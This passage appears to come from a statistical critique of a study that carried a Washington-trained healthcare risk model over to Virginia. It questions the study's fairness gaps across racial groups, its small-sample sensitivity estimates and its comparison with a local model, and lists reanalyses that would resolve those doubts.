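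The most likely explanation is that the fairness analysis used different thresholds from the accuracy analysis. If so, the small gaps in sensitivity between groups may be weak evidence of fairness. A model that flags nobody or everybody has no gap, because its sensitivity is 0% or 100% in every group. The domain-adversarial network's gap is small because, at the thresholds used for fairness, it apparently missed at least 84% of the outcomes in every group.

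Adaptation to Virginia also doesn't distinguish the fair models from the unfair ones. Gaps were above 0.5 for both the Virginia model, which was trained only on Virginia data, and the meta-ensemble, which used data from 18,208 Virginians to combine the other models' predictions.

### Fifteen outcomes among Native American members

The test set included 53 Native American members. For this group, the Washington model had a sensitivity of 0.867 and a false positive rate of 0.921. These rates equal 13/15 and 35/38, and the denominators add up to 53, so 15 members had the outcome and 38 did not. The table gives 95% intervals calculated with the Agresti-Coull method described earlier.

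| Model | Outcomes flagged | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington model | 13 of 15 | 87% | 61% to 97% |
| Enhanced MAML | 12 of 15 | 80% | 54% to 93% |
| Virginia model | 3 of 15 | 20% | 7% to 46% |
| Meta-ensemble | 3 of 15 | 20% | 7% to 46% |
| Domain-adversarial network | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0% to 24% |

Each of the 15 people moves these figures by almost 7 percentage points, but flagging 13 of them instead of 3 is too large a difference to be chance, so the models clearly differ in how they classify this group. Still, the Washington model did no better than picking 48 members at random. It flagged 48 of the group's 53 members, and 27% of those it flagged had the outcome, compared with 28% of the whole group.

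The Native American members may also account for the largest gap in the study, the Washington model's equalized odds difference of 0.897. Basu and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the model's sensitivity of 4.8% in the "Other or unknown" group. For that to be the whole explanation, sensitivity in another group would have to be 94.5%. But the equalized odds difference also covers false positive rates. The false positive rate for Native American members was 92.1%, so a rate of 2.4% in any other group would produce the same 0.897, and the figure would then depend on 38 people. The paper does not give enough group results to show which explanation is right, and it gives no confidence intervals for any fairness figure.

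The low sensitivity in the "Other or unknown" group is less likely to be due to chance. If its members had the outcome as often as everyone else, about 150 of those in the test set had it, and the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 2% to 10%. But this group combines people of several races with people whose race nobody recorded. Race was also one of the model's predictors, so the model may have given these people low risks simply because of the label.

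### Which conclusions hold up

The Washington model seems to predict outcomes in Virginia better than chance. Its AUC was 0.725 for the main outcome, 0.657 for emergency visits and 0.590 for hospital stays, and all three confidence intervals exclude 0.5. The paper gives no results for the 3,112 Washington members set aside for testing, so readers can't tell how much performance the model lost in Virginia or whether the fairness gap of 0.897 already existed in Washington.

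The paper is also right that no one should use the model's raw predictions in Virginia. But if the predictions are wrong because fields are empty or mismatched, recalibration would only hide the problem.

The evidence that an imported model beats a local one is much weaker. The Washington model was trained on 14,520 people and the Virginia model on 2,023, even though 20,231 Virginians were available for training. Basu and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and limit their advice to organizations with little local data. But when they predicted emergency visits alone, the Virginia model did better, with an AUC of 0.708 compared with 0.657 for the Washington model. They nevertheless describe the separate analyses as consistent with the main one.

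At a fixed threshold, the large difference in the share of Black members cannot by itself explain the Washington model's fairness gap. The article gives no sensitivity or false positive rate for Black members under any model, although the study could have produced useful evidence about them. If Black members had the outcome as often as other members, the Virginia test set would include about 650 Black members with the outcome, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about 4 percentage points.

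### Analyses that would settle the rest

The paper lists a public code repository that is meant to include the full analysis code and the results tables from the real data. Together with the supplement, this is the first place to look for explanations of the zeros, the thresholds and the size of the test set. Settling the remaining questions would take the following steps, in this order:

1. Publish four counts for each racial group, model and state: people with and without the outcome, flagged and not flagged. These would establish the outcome rate and every fairness gap, and show whether the accuracy and fairness tables used the same thresholds.
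2. Return to the original claims and enrollment files to recover the missing hospital visits, medications and race labels. If the visits or medications can't be recovered, remove those predictors in both states and rebuild the models.
3. Measure the Washington model's performance in Washington. The 3,112 held-out members probably include only about 36 Black members with the outcome, which would give a margin of error of about 16 percentage points for sensitivity. Cross-validation on all 20,744 members would include about 240 and reduce the margin to about 6 points.
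4. Compare every model's fairness gap when each flags the same share of Virginians, such as the quarter at highest risk. A model could then no longer achieve a small gap by flagging almost nobody or almost everybody.
5. Train a plain logistic regression on all 20,231 available Virginians. This would be a fairer test of whether a local model is better than an imported one.
6. Rebuild the Washington model without race as a predictor, to see whether the label itself caused the low sensitivity in the "Other or unknown" group.
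7. If a gap remains in Virginia that did not exist in Washington, standardize the two states' members on age and illness within each racial group.
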